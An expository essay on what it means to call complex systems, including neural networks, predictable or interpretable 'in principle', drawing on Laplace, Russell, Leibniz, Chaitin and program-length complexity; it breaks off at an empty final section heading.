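# What it means to call a complex system interpretable or predictable in principle

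## What the claim "in principle" leaves open

A complex system is usually understood as one with many interacting parts, whose overall behaviour is hard to work out from the behaviour of each part alone. Examples include weather, economies, brains and large neural networks. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that no standard definition exists, and they place such systems somewhere between a mechanical clock and a roll of the dice. Scientists and philosophers often say that a complex system is predictable "in principle", or that someone could in principle explain what it does, while admitting that nobody can do either today. They are setting aside practical obstacles, such as poor instruments or slow computers. They usually don't say which obstacles count as merely practical, but whether the claim is true depends on this.

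Some vocabulary is needed to see why. A system's state is the values of all the quantities that describe it at one moment. Its law of evolution is the rule that leads from the state at one moment to the state at a later one. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use a pond of fast-breeding fish as their toy case. The state of the pond is a single number r, the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond could hold, and one law they consider gives next week's density from this week's:

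r(next week) = 4 × r × (1 − r)

If r starts at 0.2, it goes to 0.64, then to 0.9216, then to about 0.29. A system like this is deterministic, which means that its laws and its state at one time fix its state at every later time. If x₀ is the initial state and fₜ is the law applied for a time t, the state at time t is fₜ(x₀).

Predicting the system means working out fₜ(x₀) before time t. An explanation is, roughly, an account of why the system behaved as it did, but people disagree about what such an account must contain. In the fish example, one person might offer the formula itself, and another might say that an overcrowded pond leaves few survivors for the following week.

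### Determinism and predictability

The best-known statement of determinism conflates it with predictability. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every body, and is vast enough to analyse the data. For this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers call it Laplace's demon.

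The picture contains two claims, that the world's present state and laws fix what follows, and that the intelligence can learn that state and those laws and calculate the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats these claims as logically unconnected when the predictors are finite and inside the world. A deterministic system can be unpredictable to all such predictors, for instance because it is chaotic and tiny measurement errors grow. A system can also be predictable in some respect without being deterministic. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou et al., 2023) reports 350,757 coin flips by 48 people, of which 175,421, or 50.01%, came up heads. Anyone could have forecast that share to within a fraction of a percentage point, and just as accurately if every flip had been irreducibly random.

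Determinism is a property of a system, while predictability is a relation between a system and a predictor. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability. Xu and colleagues define predictability as the upper limit of prediction accuracy. Although this sounds like a property of the system alone, it also depends on the data available to the predictor.

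Laplace was less confused about this than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the human mind will always remain infinitely removed from the intelligence he had described, and the passage leads up to a defence of probability. He held that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, that the only difference comes from our ignorance, and that we use probability because of that ignorance. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), a blog post, takes this to be his real point. Laplace also had not proved that the world is deterministic. According to *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (2014), he could not have derived this from mechanics, because the theorem he needed, on when equations of motion have a unique solution, came later. He relied instead on general philosophical principles, including the principle of sufficient reason, that nothing happens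 without a cause that produces it.

### The blanks

A system is predictable when a specified predictor can work out its later state in advance, to a stated accuracy and with stated resources. Calling a system "predictable in principle" without saying more leaves four things unspecified: who the predictor is, what they may measure and how precisely, which formulae they may use, and what accuracy and use of resources are acceptable.

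Laplace made the most generous assumption he could about each of them. Frigg and colleagues divide his demon's powers into knowing the exact initial state, knowing the true law, and calculating arbitrarily fast, and ask what happens to apprentices who lack some of these. Their Senior Apprentice knows the true law but has only imprecise measurements. Their Freshman also has imprecise measurements, and his law is slightly wrong. He uses the formula for the fish given above, but the true law adds a small correction to it. Over a single week, the two laws' values for r never differ by more than 0.005.

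The Freshman hopes that a nearly true law will give nearly true forecasts. To test this, Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values compatible with the true one, ran them forward under both the true law and the Freshman's, and counted how many landed in each of 32 equal intervals. The two sets of forecasts overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four. After eight weeks they did not overlap, and the Freshman's forecast rated what actually happened as very unlikely. This is one simulated pond from one starting point, though the paper adds a general mathematical argument. Even this one case shows that "with a good formula" is too vague a way to fill the blank, because the same formula gave good forecasts for a month and misleading ones after two.

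Predictability in principle also depends on whether the predictor is part of the system. Laplace's intelligence observes the universe from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, according to mathematical work from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, even an infinite intelligence could not have the computing power to predict a world it is part of.

Laplace used the return of Halley's comet as a prime example of prediction, but he left vague how much calculation a prediction may take and how accurate it must be. Alexis Clairaut calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would alter the comet's path and, after "immense calculations", put its closest approach to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted the forecast as confirmed by observation but didn't say how many days' error he would have accepted.

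Take a coin toss and fill in the blanks. Let the predictor be an engineer with a tossing machine, who can set the starting side and the force exactly, who may use Newton's mechanics, and who has to be right every time. On those terms the toss is predictable. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery built such a machine, and the Mathematical Association of America, or MAA (2009), reports that it could make the coin come up heads on every toss, since two flips with the same force have the same outcome. (One might complain that the engineer controls the state instead of measuring it. Either way she knows it in advance, which is all that the claim requires.)

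The claim is false if the predictor is a spectator who sees only which side faces up before a person flips the coin, and who has to be right nine times in ten. In the model that Diaconis and his colleagues proposed, her best bet is the side that started face up, because a hand-flipped coin wobbles in a way that keeps that side uppermost for slightly more of the flight. Bartoš and colleagues found that this rule was right in 178,079 of their 350,757 flips, or 50.8%. Even for the thrower whose flips showed the strongest bias, it was right only 60% of the time. In the standard physical model, the hand-flipped coin is still as deterministic as the one in the machine.

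"Interpretable in principle" has the same blanks, with explanations in the place of formulae, and one more: understandable to whom. The tides make a good case, because the standard formula for them is also an explanation of sorts. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, in NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?*, gives the height h of the tide at time t as a mean level plus a sum of 37 cosine curves:

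h = H₀ + Σ f H cos(at + (V₀ + u) − K)

Each curve stands for one periodic motion of the Earth, Moon and Sun. Astronomy supplies its speed a, its starting position in the cycle (V₀ + u), and a factor f that adjusts its size for the year. The average size H and the lag K differ from harbour to harbour, and an analyst must estimate them from local water-level records. Observing all 37 curves directly takes a year of data. The largest lunar curve peaks twice every 24 hours and 50 minutes. The extra 50 minutes is the time a spot on the turning Earth needs to catch up with the Moon, which has meanwhile moved along its orbit.

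For someone who knows a little astronomy and wonders why high water comes later each day, that last remark is an explanation, and the tide is interpretable. A swimmer who has never met a cosine learns nothing about why the water rises from the same 37 sizes and lags, although the numbers are just as accurate. A harbourmaster in Baltimore who knows all the astronomy may still ask why the water is two feet above the forecast this afternoon, which none of the 37 curves can explain. According to NOAA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the likely cause is wind blowing along Chesapeake Bay, and the agency's tide predictions cannot include such effects. The curves also leave out air pressure. A difference of one hectopascal from the average can shift the water by a centimetre, according to Land Information New Zealand's *Meteorological effects on tides*. Whether the Moon and Sun explain "the tide at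 Baltimore" depends on how many inches one is prepared to leave unexplained.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a separate weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative number with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation. For example, a unit that receives 2 and 3 and has weights 0.5 and −1 computes 1 − 3 = −2, so under that rule its activation is 0. The next layer takes these activations as inputs, and so on until the last layer produces the output. In a language model, the output is a score for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

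Real language models also use other operations, but those are arithmetic too. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps, over an enormous number of examples, so that the outputs improve. Large models have many billions of weights.

The weights and the input fix every activation, layer after layer, so a forward pass is deterministic in the way the fish pond is. However, different machines may round differently, and a chatbot's operator usually adds a random draw when picking the next word from the scores. Meteorologists can blame a failed storm forecast on incomplete measurements of the air, but missing measurements can't explain a failure to predict a network. Anyone who holds the weights can read every activation to the last digit, overwrite any of them in the middle of a run, and repeat the run as often as they like.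 Members of the public with only a chat window can't do any of this, but only because they don't have the company's permission.

A network's program file therefore provides two of the three powers that Laplace imagined, knowledge of the state and knowledge of the law. The third is computing power, and a forward pass on suitable hardware often takes a fraction of a second. Yet the people who built a large network often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, or predict what it will do with an untried input except by running it. For networks, the argument is then about which formulae and explanations count, who has to understand them, and how much effort that may take.

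People disagree about how to fill these blanks. Bertrand Russell argued that some formula will fit the history of any measurable system. If he was right, the bare claim is trivial, because no possible system could make it false. Leibniz had seen this problem more than two centuries earlier and required the formula to be simple. In the 1960s, mathematicians made this requirement exact by measuring the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. Work on chaos, undecidability and computational irreducibility suggests that prediction can fail even for someone who knows the system's state and the law it follows. Some neural network researchers expect to find algorithms inside networks that a person can follow, while others suspect that a trained network may have no explanation small enough for people to understand. Researchers who work on causal abstraction test whether a simpler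 algorithm explains a network by changing corresponding parts of both and checking whether the two still match.

These views disagree on three questions. The first is which mappings between a network and an algorithm count, since a researcher who may redescribe the activations in any way might be able to match them to almost any algorithm. The second is how short or easy to work through an explanation must be. The complete record of a forward pass leaves nothing out, but no human could get through it. The third is whether an explanation must predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Xu and colleagues give a reason to require such predictions, which is that a theorist can nearly always find a model that accounts for events after they have happened. They repeat a saying from economics that theories explaining an economic crisis are everywhere, but none of them can predict it.

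## Why some formula fits every measurable system

The argument that every measurable system obeys some formula comes from *On the Notion of Cause* (1912), in which Russell urged philosophers to stop using the word "cause". He pointed out that astronomers who study gravitation use a formula instead. The formula takes the arrangement of the planets at two moments and gives their arrangement at any other moment, earlier or later, without identifying one arrangement as a cause and another as an effect.

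Russell accordingly defined determinism in terms of formulae. On his definition, a system is deterministic if some function f gives its state Eₜ at any time t from t itself and some data e₁, e₂, …, eₙ about the system at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ:

Eₜ = f(e₁, t₁, e₂, t₂, …, eₙ, tₙ, t)

For the solar system, the data could be the two arrangements of the planets. Russell used "determine" in a purely logical sense, in which some quantities determine another if it is a function of them. By this definition, the future determines the past exactly as much as the past determines the future.

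A few pages on, he saw that this definition might exclude nothing. If one allows "formulae of any degree of complexity, however great", then any system whose state depends on measurable quantities seems to be deterministic. His illustration is a single particle, which may move in any way at all. At each moment the particle is in one place, so each of its three coordinates has one value. A function is just a pairing of every input with exactly one output. It doesn't have to follow a pattern, or be any shorter than a full list of the pairs. Pairing each time with the particle's coordinates at that time therefore gives three functions:

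x = f₁(t), y = f₂(t), z = f₃(t)

These equations fit Russell's definition, although they depend only on the time and not on the data e₁, …, eₙ. So the particle is deterministic, and the same reasoning applies to every other particle and to the state of the whole material universe.

The flaw in the argument is that it works however the particle moves. It works equally well for the coin flips that Bartoš and colleagues recorded. Their log pairs each flip's number with heads or tails, so it is a function that "determines" the result of flip 200,000, but nobody could have consulted that entry before the flip took place. Russell concluded that calling the universe deterministic in this sense conveys no information about it.

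One could object that a function need not have a formula, since a formula is normally a finite string of symbols. A finite set of measurements, each recorded to a finite number of digits, always has one, because a table of the results will do. But a particle that moves continuously passes through infinitely many moments, and most functions of that kind have no finite formula. (Mathematicians can number all the finite strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not all the functions.) Russell accepted that the formulae might be of "strictly infinite complexity", so that nobody could write them down, but said that this might seem to be a detail "except from the point of view of our knowledge". That exception matters a great deal if the question is whether anyone can predict the system.

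An earlier example in the essay shows how little "determines" can mean. Russell supposes that each state of a man's brain corresponds to exactly one state of his mind, and vice versa. A brain is very unlikely to be in precisely the same state twice, so each of its states also corresponds to exactly one state of the material universe. Therefore, if a few states of the universe determine its whole history, the same number of states of the man's mind determine it too. Russell used this to argue that mind is no more subject to matter than matter is to mind. But nobody can work out tomorrow's weather on Neptune from a man's thoughts, so determining the universe's history in this sense doesn't make it predictable in practice.

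Russell's treatment of free will depends on distinguishing this empty sense of determinism from a substantive one. He held that whether human choices belong to a deterministic system is a question of fact, and that the reasons for thinking they do are strong but not conclusive. Some choices may not be determined, "except in the sense in which we found that everything must be determined". That sense can't threaten anyone's freedom, because a function from times to choices would exist even for a perfectly free agent. Russell didn't think substantive determinism threatened freedom either, and he judged the problem of free will to be mainly illusory. In his view, people fear determinism because they imagine that causes compel their effects as governments compel their subjects. But compulsion involves a thwarted desire, so someone who does what he wishes isn't compelled, even if others could have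 predicted his wishes.

### Two formulae for the same measurements

Suppose that someone measures how far a ball has rolled down a ramp, and gets 0, 1, 4 and 9 at times 0, 1, 2 and 3. The formula t² fits these measurements. So does

t² + t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

because the added product is zero at each of the four times. At time 4 the product is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and the forecasts separate:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
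|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| t² + t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 40 | 145 |

There are infinitely many other rivals. If the added product is multiplied by any constant c, the result still fits all four measurements, but the forecast for time 4 becomes 16 + 24c. One can therefore get any forecast by choosing c. Setting c to 1/24 gives 17, and setting it to −2/3 gives 0. More data don't solve the problem. If the fifth measurement is 16, all these rivals fail, but including a further factor of (t − 4) in the product produces a new family of formulae that fit all five measurements and give different forecasts for time 5. The formulae also differ between measurements. At time 1.5, t² gives 2.25 and the rival in the table gives 2.81. So knowing that some formula fits the measurements does not provide a forecast.

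Russell made the same point about the law of gravitation. Infinitely many other formulae fit everything astronomers have observed and diverge from it later. Scientists choose the simplest formula that fits, a practice Russell called a methodological precept, not a law of nature. If that formula fails, they will switch to the simplest one that still fits, without feeling that an axiom has been disproved. In Russell's example, the compilers of the 1915 *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of astronomical tables for sailors, assume that the law of gravitation will hold until the end of that year. They assume nothing about 1916 until they start on the next volume. Russell also warned against generalising from the success of simple laws in physics. The advanced sciences may be advanced only because their subject matter happens to obey simple laws. If so, their success is no reason to expect such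 laws for brains or economies.

He did suggest a repair, which was to ban formulae that mention the time. The laws of mechanics give the accelerations of bodies from their arrangement, whatever the date. The ban disqualifies both formulae in the table, but both can come back in another form. If x is the present measurement, the rule "next value = (√x + 1)²" generates 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 without mentioning the time. The rule

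next value = (√x + 1)² + x(x − 1)(x − 4)/15

generates 0, 1, 4 and 9 as well, and then 40.

If the measurements had been 0, 1, 0 and 2, the ban would leave no rule that fits, because 0 would have to lead both to 1 and to 2. However, a theorist can make a rule fit by counting the previous measurement as part of the state. And if no state ever recurs, the ban excludes nothing, since each state has only one successor. Russell wrote that the ban did "much to diminish" the difficulty, though he didn't know whether it was sufficient. But he also thought it highly improbable that the whole state of the universe would ever recur, and if it never does, the ban doesn't diminish the difficulty at all.

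### Determinism as a property of theories

A better reply begins from the fact that each of Russell's functions fits a single history, the one that took place. The logician Richard Montague and the philosopher of science John Earman defined determinism for theories instead. A theory is compatible with some possible histories and incompatible with others. It is deterministic if any two histories that are compatible with it, and that agree at one time, agree at all times. In symbols, for any two such histories h and h′:

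if h(t) = h′(t) at some time t, then h(s) = h′(s) at every time s

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a weaker version of determinism, in which a system's present state fixes only its later states. The fish pond in Frigg and colleagues' example meets only this weaker version. Densities of 0.2 and 0.8 both lead to 0.64 the following week, so two ponds can start out different and be identical from then on.

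On this definition, determinism can fail. The philosopher John Norton imagined a ball at rest on the top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws are compatible with the ball staying there for ever. They are also, Norton argued, compatible with its starting to slide at any moment and in any direction, although nothing pushes it. One history in which the ball stays put and another in which it slides north at noon agree all morning and disagree in the afternoon, so the theory is not deterministic. Both histories pass Russell's test, since the ball has one position at each time in either of them. (As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system.)

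This gives "Newton's theory is deterministic" some content. But people who call a system predictable in principle are usually talking about the system, not a particular theory of it, so someone has to supply the theory. Suppose the ball did slide north at noon, and a theorist offers a complete list of its positions throughout the day as her law of nature. Her theory is deterministic because only one history is compatible with the list. She could do the same with the log of coin flips. If any set of statements can count as a theory, every system has a true deterministic theory, and calling a system predictable in principle is as trivial as it was before.

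Russell had already described the problem with such a law elsewhere in his essay. If an event is defined so narrowly that it includes the exact force with which someone strikes a match, and every other circumstance, it will happen at most once, and a law about it will give no information. In *How Causal Realism Survived Russell's Attack*, Jovanović and Lazarević (2025) treat this as half of a dilemma, which they consider his key objection to the existence of causes. The other half is that if the event is described loosely, the match may fail to light because it is damp. Jovanović and Lazarević defend causes by arguing that causation could be real without being part of fundamental physics, so long as philosophers can define it in terms of things that are. They set aside Russell's remarks about determinism as peripheral to that dispute, so their defence does not affect the triviality argument.

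A philosopher who wants to deny that the list of positions is a law needs an account of what makes something a law. Earman takes the laws to be the system of regularities that best sums up everything that ever happens, where a good system is both simple and strong. A complete list is as strong as possible but too long to be simple, so this account excludes it, but only by making simplicity part of the definition of a law. Other philosophers think laws make things happen, which a list of what happened does not do. They may be right, but we can't tell from the record of one afternoon on the dome whether a law of that kind produced it.

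Repeated trials can help distinguish a general law from a list of observations. If someone puts a second ball on the dome, the list of the first ball's positions doesn't predict where the second will go, whereas a general law does, and its prediction may be wrong. If two balls start in the same state and move differently, no deterministic theory stated in terms of those quantities can fit both. But the theorist can still add a quantity to the state, such as the trial number, and write a longer list. Repeated trials therefore rule out a trivial fit only if the theorist must decide beforehand which quantities make up the state and which statements may count as laws.

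### Neural networks and their traces

The designers of a neural network have settled both of these in the program file. The forward pass is a finite, exact formula that covers every input the network can accept, so nobody has to guess at one. To find out what a network will do, one can run a copy of it on the same input. If that counts as predicting, every network that anyone could build is predictable.

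The same goes for explanation. Take a network with one input x and two units, A and B. Unit A computes x − 1 and unit B computes x − 3, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is A's activation minus twice B's. For an input of 4, the complete record of the computation is short:

- A: 4 − 1 = 3
- B: 4 − 3 = 1
- output: 3 − 2 × 1 = 1

Such a record is called a trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the "straightforward explanation" of the output and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. Someone may make an arithmetic error in writing out a trace, but every network has a correct trace for every input, so the claim that one exists can't be false.

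A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), scores the straightforward explanation against a list of virtues from the philosophy of science. The explanation scores well for being accurate and consistent, and for following the causes step by step from input to output. The paper classes it as a valid explanation by the standards of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings. But the explanation scores badly on simplicity, because it doesn't compress the weights at all, and on unification, because it treats every input separately. It also loses marks for making no new predictions and for being easy to vary, since a small change to a single weight typically makes no difference to how well the network performs.

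The claim about new predictions is true of a trace, which covers only one input. It is less clearly true of the forward pass as a formula, which gives the right output for untried inputs if someone does the arithmetic. The trace of the two-unit network above is also a good explanation of why the output is 1, and anyone can check it in a few seconds. The trace of a large language model fails as an explanation because it has billions of such steps.

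### Networks as decision trees

One way to try to make a network easier to follow is to rewrite it as a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. Nurses use similar charts to sort patients in an emergency department. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, proved that a tree can exactly reproduce any network whose units apply a piecewise linear rule, meaning one whose graph is made of straight segments, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. He concluded that neural networks are "interpretable by design" and that the idea of them as black boxes is obsolete.

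The two-unit network shows how the conversion works. Each unit is either on, with an activation above zero, or off. Once one knows which units are on, the remaining arithmetic is a single linear formula. So the tree asks about each unit in turn, and has a formula at the end of each branch:

- If x is at most 1, both units are off and the output is 0.
- If x is above 1 and at most 3, only A is on and the output is x − 1.
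- If x is above 3, both are on and the output is (x − 1) − 2(x − 3), or 5 − x.

Two units have four combinations of on and off, but B can't be on while A is off, because any number above 3 is also above 1. Aytekin prunes impossible branches like this one.

The rewriting does help here. The tree shows that the output rises and then falls, and that it keeps falling however large x becomes, which the trace for x = 4 couldn't show. Aytekin converts a small network that he trained to compute x², and the tree shows why the network loses accuracy outside the range of its training examples. The formula on each outermost branch is a straight line, so its output grows too slowly to match x².

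But each additional unit can double the number of branches. Aytekin points out that a first layer with 64 filters (groups of units that look for the same pattern in different places) already gives at least 2⁶⁴ branches, which he calls intractable. Reading them at one per second would take about 585 billion years. Pruning removes branches that no input can reach, but many may remain. An earlier paper, *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), presented a similar exact conversion, acknowledged that the direct tree grows exponentially with the network, and proposed a way to deal with this growth.

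Jaakkola and Lee's *Locally Constant Networks* constructs networks that behave like trees, and shows that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M end points because the branches share weights. This suggests that writing a network out as a tree expands a description that was already compact. For smooth rules, which have no straight segments, an exact tree would need infinitely many branches. Aytekin's theorem also doesn't cover some operations in language models, such as multiplying activations by one another.

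To explain a single output, one only has to follow the path that the input takes through the tree, which means 64 questions for a layer of 64 units. In the tree of a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, a typical first question would be whether a weighted sum of 784 brightness values is greater than zero, whereas the nurse only has to check whether the patient's temperature is above 38 degrees. Answering the network's question means multiplying 784 numbers by 784 weights and adding up the results, which is the calculation that the unit performed in the first place. The path through the tree is therefore the same trace, rewritten as a list of questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that even simple kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear formulae, can be hard to interpret when they are very large. People trust decision trees because the ones they have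 seen were short and had questions about familiar things, but an exact conversion preserves neither property.

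## Restricting the formulae that count

If every system obeys some formula, saying that a system obeys one is informative only if the kind of formula is restricted. Leibniz singled out simple formulae in *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686). He claimed that if someone jots down points on a sheet of paper at random, some line with a single formula passes through all of them in the order they were drawn.

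Suppose that three ink spots land at (2, 5), (7, 1) and (3, 3), in centimetres from the corner of the page. If i is the number of the spot, these two formulae run through them in order:

x = 2 + 5(i − 1) − 4.5(i − 1)(i − 2)

y = 5 − 4(i − 1) + 3(i − 1)(i − 2)

Every additional spot would need another term in each formula. The three spots have six coordinates and the formulae contain six adjustable numbers, so writing out the formulae takes at least as much space as listing the spots.

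Leibniz wrote of such cases that "when the formula is very complex, that which conforms to it passes for irregular". He was arguing that God does nothing disorderly, even when working miracles, and he accepted that any world God might have made would have been regular, in the sense that some formula would fit it. More daringly, he claimed that God chose the world that is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena". The mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2016), in *Doing Mathematics Differently*, reads the passage as a test for laws, under which points obey a law only if a simple equation fits them. This goes a little beyond Leibniz, who wasn't trying to define a law of nature, but it is a natural next step.

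The mathematician and physicist Hermann Weyl took that step in lectures of 1932, which Chaitin (2002) quotes in *On the intelligibility of the universe*. According to Weyl, the assertion that strict laws govern nature is "devoid of all content" unless one adds that the laws are mathematically simple. But the line between simple and complicated functions shifts as mathematics develops, so the meaning of "law of nature" shifts too, and Weyl thought that this weakened determinism as a doctrine about the world. Chaitin points out that measuring simplicity by the size of an equation requires first deciding whether the notation includes Bessel functions, which describe the vibrations of a drum, among other things. A Bessel function has a short symbol, but writing it out in powers of x takes an infinite series.

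### Laws as short programs

Chaitin's solution was to replace equations with computer programs. In *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, he defines a theory as a program that calculates the observations, and he counts observations as having no theory if no program substantially smaller than the data outputs them. Programs and data are both strings of bits, so one can compare their lengths directly. A very short program can output a million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 by printing "01" 500,000 times. For a log of coin flips, a programmer can usually do no better than to put the whole log in the program and print it. Chaitin compares such a theory to paying off a ten-dollar debt by borrowing another ten dollars.

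The length of the shortest program that outputs a string X is its program-length complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity:

H(X) = the smallest |p| for which U(p) = X

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any other computer's programs given a description of that computer.

The program has to reproduce the data exactly, including any measurement errors. In practice it consists of a law plus a list of corrections, and the law is worth having if the two together are shorter than the data. For example, the tide formula with its 37 cosine curves needs 75 numbers from each harbour (37 sizes, 37 lags and the mean level) and gives the height of the water at every hour of a year, which is 8,760 values. The differences between those heights and the real ones still have to go on the list of corrections, but they are usually much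 smaller than the tide itself, so they take fewer digits.

Program-length complexity captures the simplicity in Leibniz's phrase but not the richness of the phenomena, which must be some other quality. Data are simple by this measure if a short program can generate them, however intricate they look. The digits of π, for example, seem patternless, yet a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants.

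### Why most data have no short law

Some formula fits any data, but a short program outputs very few of the possible strings. One can prove this by counting. There is one program of length 0 (the empty one), two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on. The number of programs shorter than n − k bits is therefore at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1

Each program outputs at most one string, so at most 2^(n−k) − 1 of the 2^n strings of n bits have a program more than k bits shorter than they are. This is a fraction smaller than 1/2^k.

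If k is 10, the fraction is less than 1 in 1,024. For example, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but only 1,023 programs of nine bits or fewer, each of which can produce at most one string. Ten bits is a tiny reduction for long data, since a single character of text usually takes eight, but fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than that, and fewer than one in 10^30 by more than 100 bits.

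The claim that a system obeys a short law is therefore false for almost all the data a system could conceivably produce, so it is informative when true. The proof shows that a program much shorter than the observations would almost never exist if the observations were random. It doesn't show that real data resemble most possible data, and records of the tides plainly don't resemble them.

### Does the language decide the length?

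Weyl's worry about notation returns with programs, since the same calculation can be short in one programming language and long in another. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Suppose that C is some other computer, with its own language. A programmer can write an interpreter, a program π that makes U imitate C, and put it in front of any program p written for C:

U(πp) = C(p)

If p is the shortest program for some data on C, then the interpreter π followed by p, written πp, outputs the same data on U. So the shortest length on U is at most the shortest length on C plus the length of π. An interpreter in the other direction gives the same bound with U and C exchanged. Neither interpreter's length depends on the data, so the shortest lengths in the two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

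An interpreter of 10,000 bits hardly matters when the data run to a billion bits, but it can decide the result when there are only 400. A theorist could even design a language in which the single letter A prints the whole of a particular log, which would make "A" an extremely short law. Chaitin lists the unimportance of the language among his theory's hidden assumptions and calls it debatable.

The choice of language can matter even for a real regularity, such as the slight bias towards the side that started face up in the coin flips that Bartoš and colleagues recorded. Encoding the 350,757 results at one bit per flip takes 350,757 bits, and someone with a list of the starting sides can use the bias to save about 50 of them. But the program must also contain instructions for decoding the results, and 50 bits is only about six characters of text. In most languages the instructions would take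 up more than the 50 bits saved, but in a language with a built-in command for this kind of decoding, they might not. So whether these data have a law shorter than themselves depends on the language, although statisticians can easily detect the bias.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a harder version of the problem in the 1950s. He invented the word "grue", which applies to a thing if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds first examined after the date. Which word looks more complicated depends on the words a person starts with. We need a date to define "grue", but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue if examined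 before the date, otherwise green) would need the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen".

Formulae have the same symmetry. The rolling ball's measurements fitted both t² and t² + t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). If a mathematician defines G(t) as the second expression, then t² becomes G(t) − t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), and the formula that looked simpler is now longer.

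The invariance theorem doesn't settle Goodman's puzzle. It guarantees that a hypothesis's length in English and its length in the grue language differ by no more than the length of a dictionary between them. That dictionary is short, but the two hypotheses about emeralds differ in length by just as little, so the theorem can't decide between them. It helps to hold the theorist to one language across many subjects, because a language built to favour one odd hypothesis has no advantage with tides, planets and coins, and may do worse. Goodman's own answer was that people should prefer the words that have served them in past predictions, which he called entrenched. This gives a reason for choosing "green", although the reason depends on the history of a language rather than on anything about emeralds.

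### Proving that there is no short law

Another objection is that nobody can compute program-length complexity. One could try running every program shorter than the data to see whether any outputs the data, but some programs run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. If a program has run for a year, we may not know whether it will ever finish.

In general, one also can't prove that a given program is the shortest one for its output. Chaitin shows this using any set of axioms from which one can't derive anything false, and a program P that generates all the proofs that follow from them, beginning with the shortest. P searches until it finds a proof that some program Q, longer than P, is the shortest program for its output, then runs Q and outputs whatever Q outputs. But P would then have the same output as Q and be shorter, so Q wouldn't be the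 shortest, and the axioms would have led to a falsehood. Since they can't do that, P must search forever, so no such proof follows from the axioms for any program longer than P.

P has to include the axioms, so it is somewhat longer than they are, and the argument doesn't rule out proving that some small programs are the shortest. For longer programs, one can prove that certain data have a short law by producing the program and running it, but one usually can't prove that data have no short law, even though the counting argument shows that this is true of nearly every possible string.

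This seems to undermine the idea that simplicity gives the claim content, because a claim that nobody can refute isn't much better than one that can't be false. One response is to accept high odds in place of proof. If a fair coin will produce the data, the counting argument gives odds of more than 1,023 to 1 that nobody will be able to shorten them by more than ten bits. This proves nothing about any particular log, but people accept much weaker odds in most of science.

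One can also choose a smaller class, such as programs of up to 30 bits that finish within a million steps. There are about 2.1 billion programs of up to 30 bits, and a processor that carries out a billion steps a second could run each of them for up to a million steps in about 25 days in total. If none outputs the data within that limit, the claim is false. Chaitin refuses to limit the running time because he thinks it would ruin an elegant theory, but a person who needs an answer within a month may prefer to limit it.

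Restricting the kind of formula can make the check even quicker. If the ball's first five readings had been 0, 1, 4, 9 and 17, the gaps between them would be 1, 3, 5 and 8, and the gaps between those gaps would be 2, 2 and 3. A quadratic formula would make the last three numbers equal, so no quadratic fits.

### Permitted functions

Mathematicians often restrict formulae by listing the functions that may appear in them. The elementary functions, for example, are those built in finitely many steps from powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions and their inverses, using arithmetic and by putting one function inside another. It follows from work by Joseph Liouville in the 1830s that the area under the bell-shaped curve exp(−x²) from 0 to x has no elementary formula, so a claim that a quantity has an elementary formula can be proved false.

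However, statisticians need this area constantly, so mathematicians gave it a name. The error function, erf(x), is the area multiplied by 2/√π. Once it is on the list of permitted functions, the area has a very short formula:

area from 0 to x = (√π/2) erf(x)

Nobody has learned anything new about the curve. The area under it was always easy to calculate. It equals x − x³/3 + x⁵/10 − x⁷/42 and so on, and at x = 0.5 those four terms give 0.46127, compared with a true value of 0.46128. The lack of an elementary formula matters to someone who wants to manipulate the expression using school algebra, but not to an engineer who just wants a number.

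### Formulae that save work

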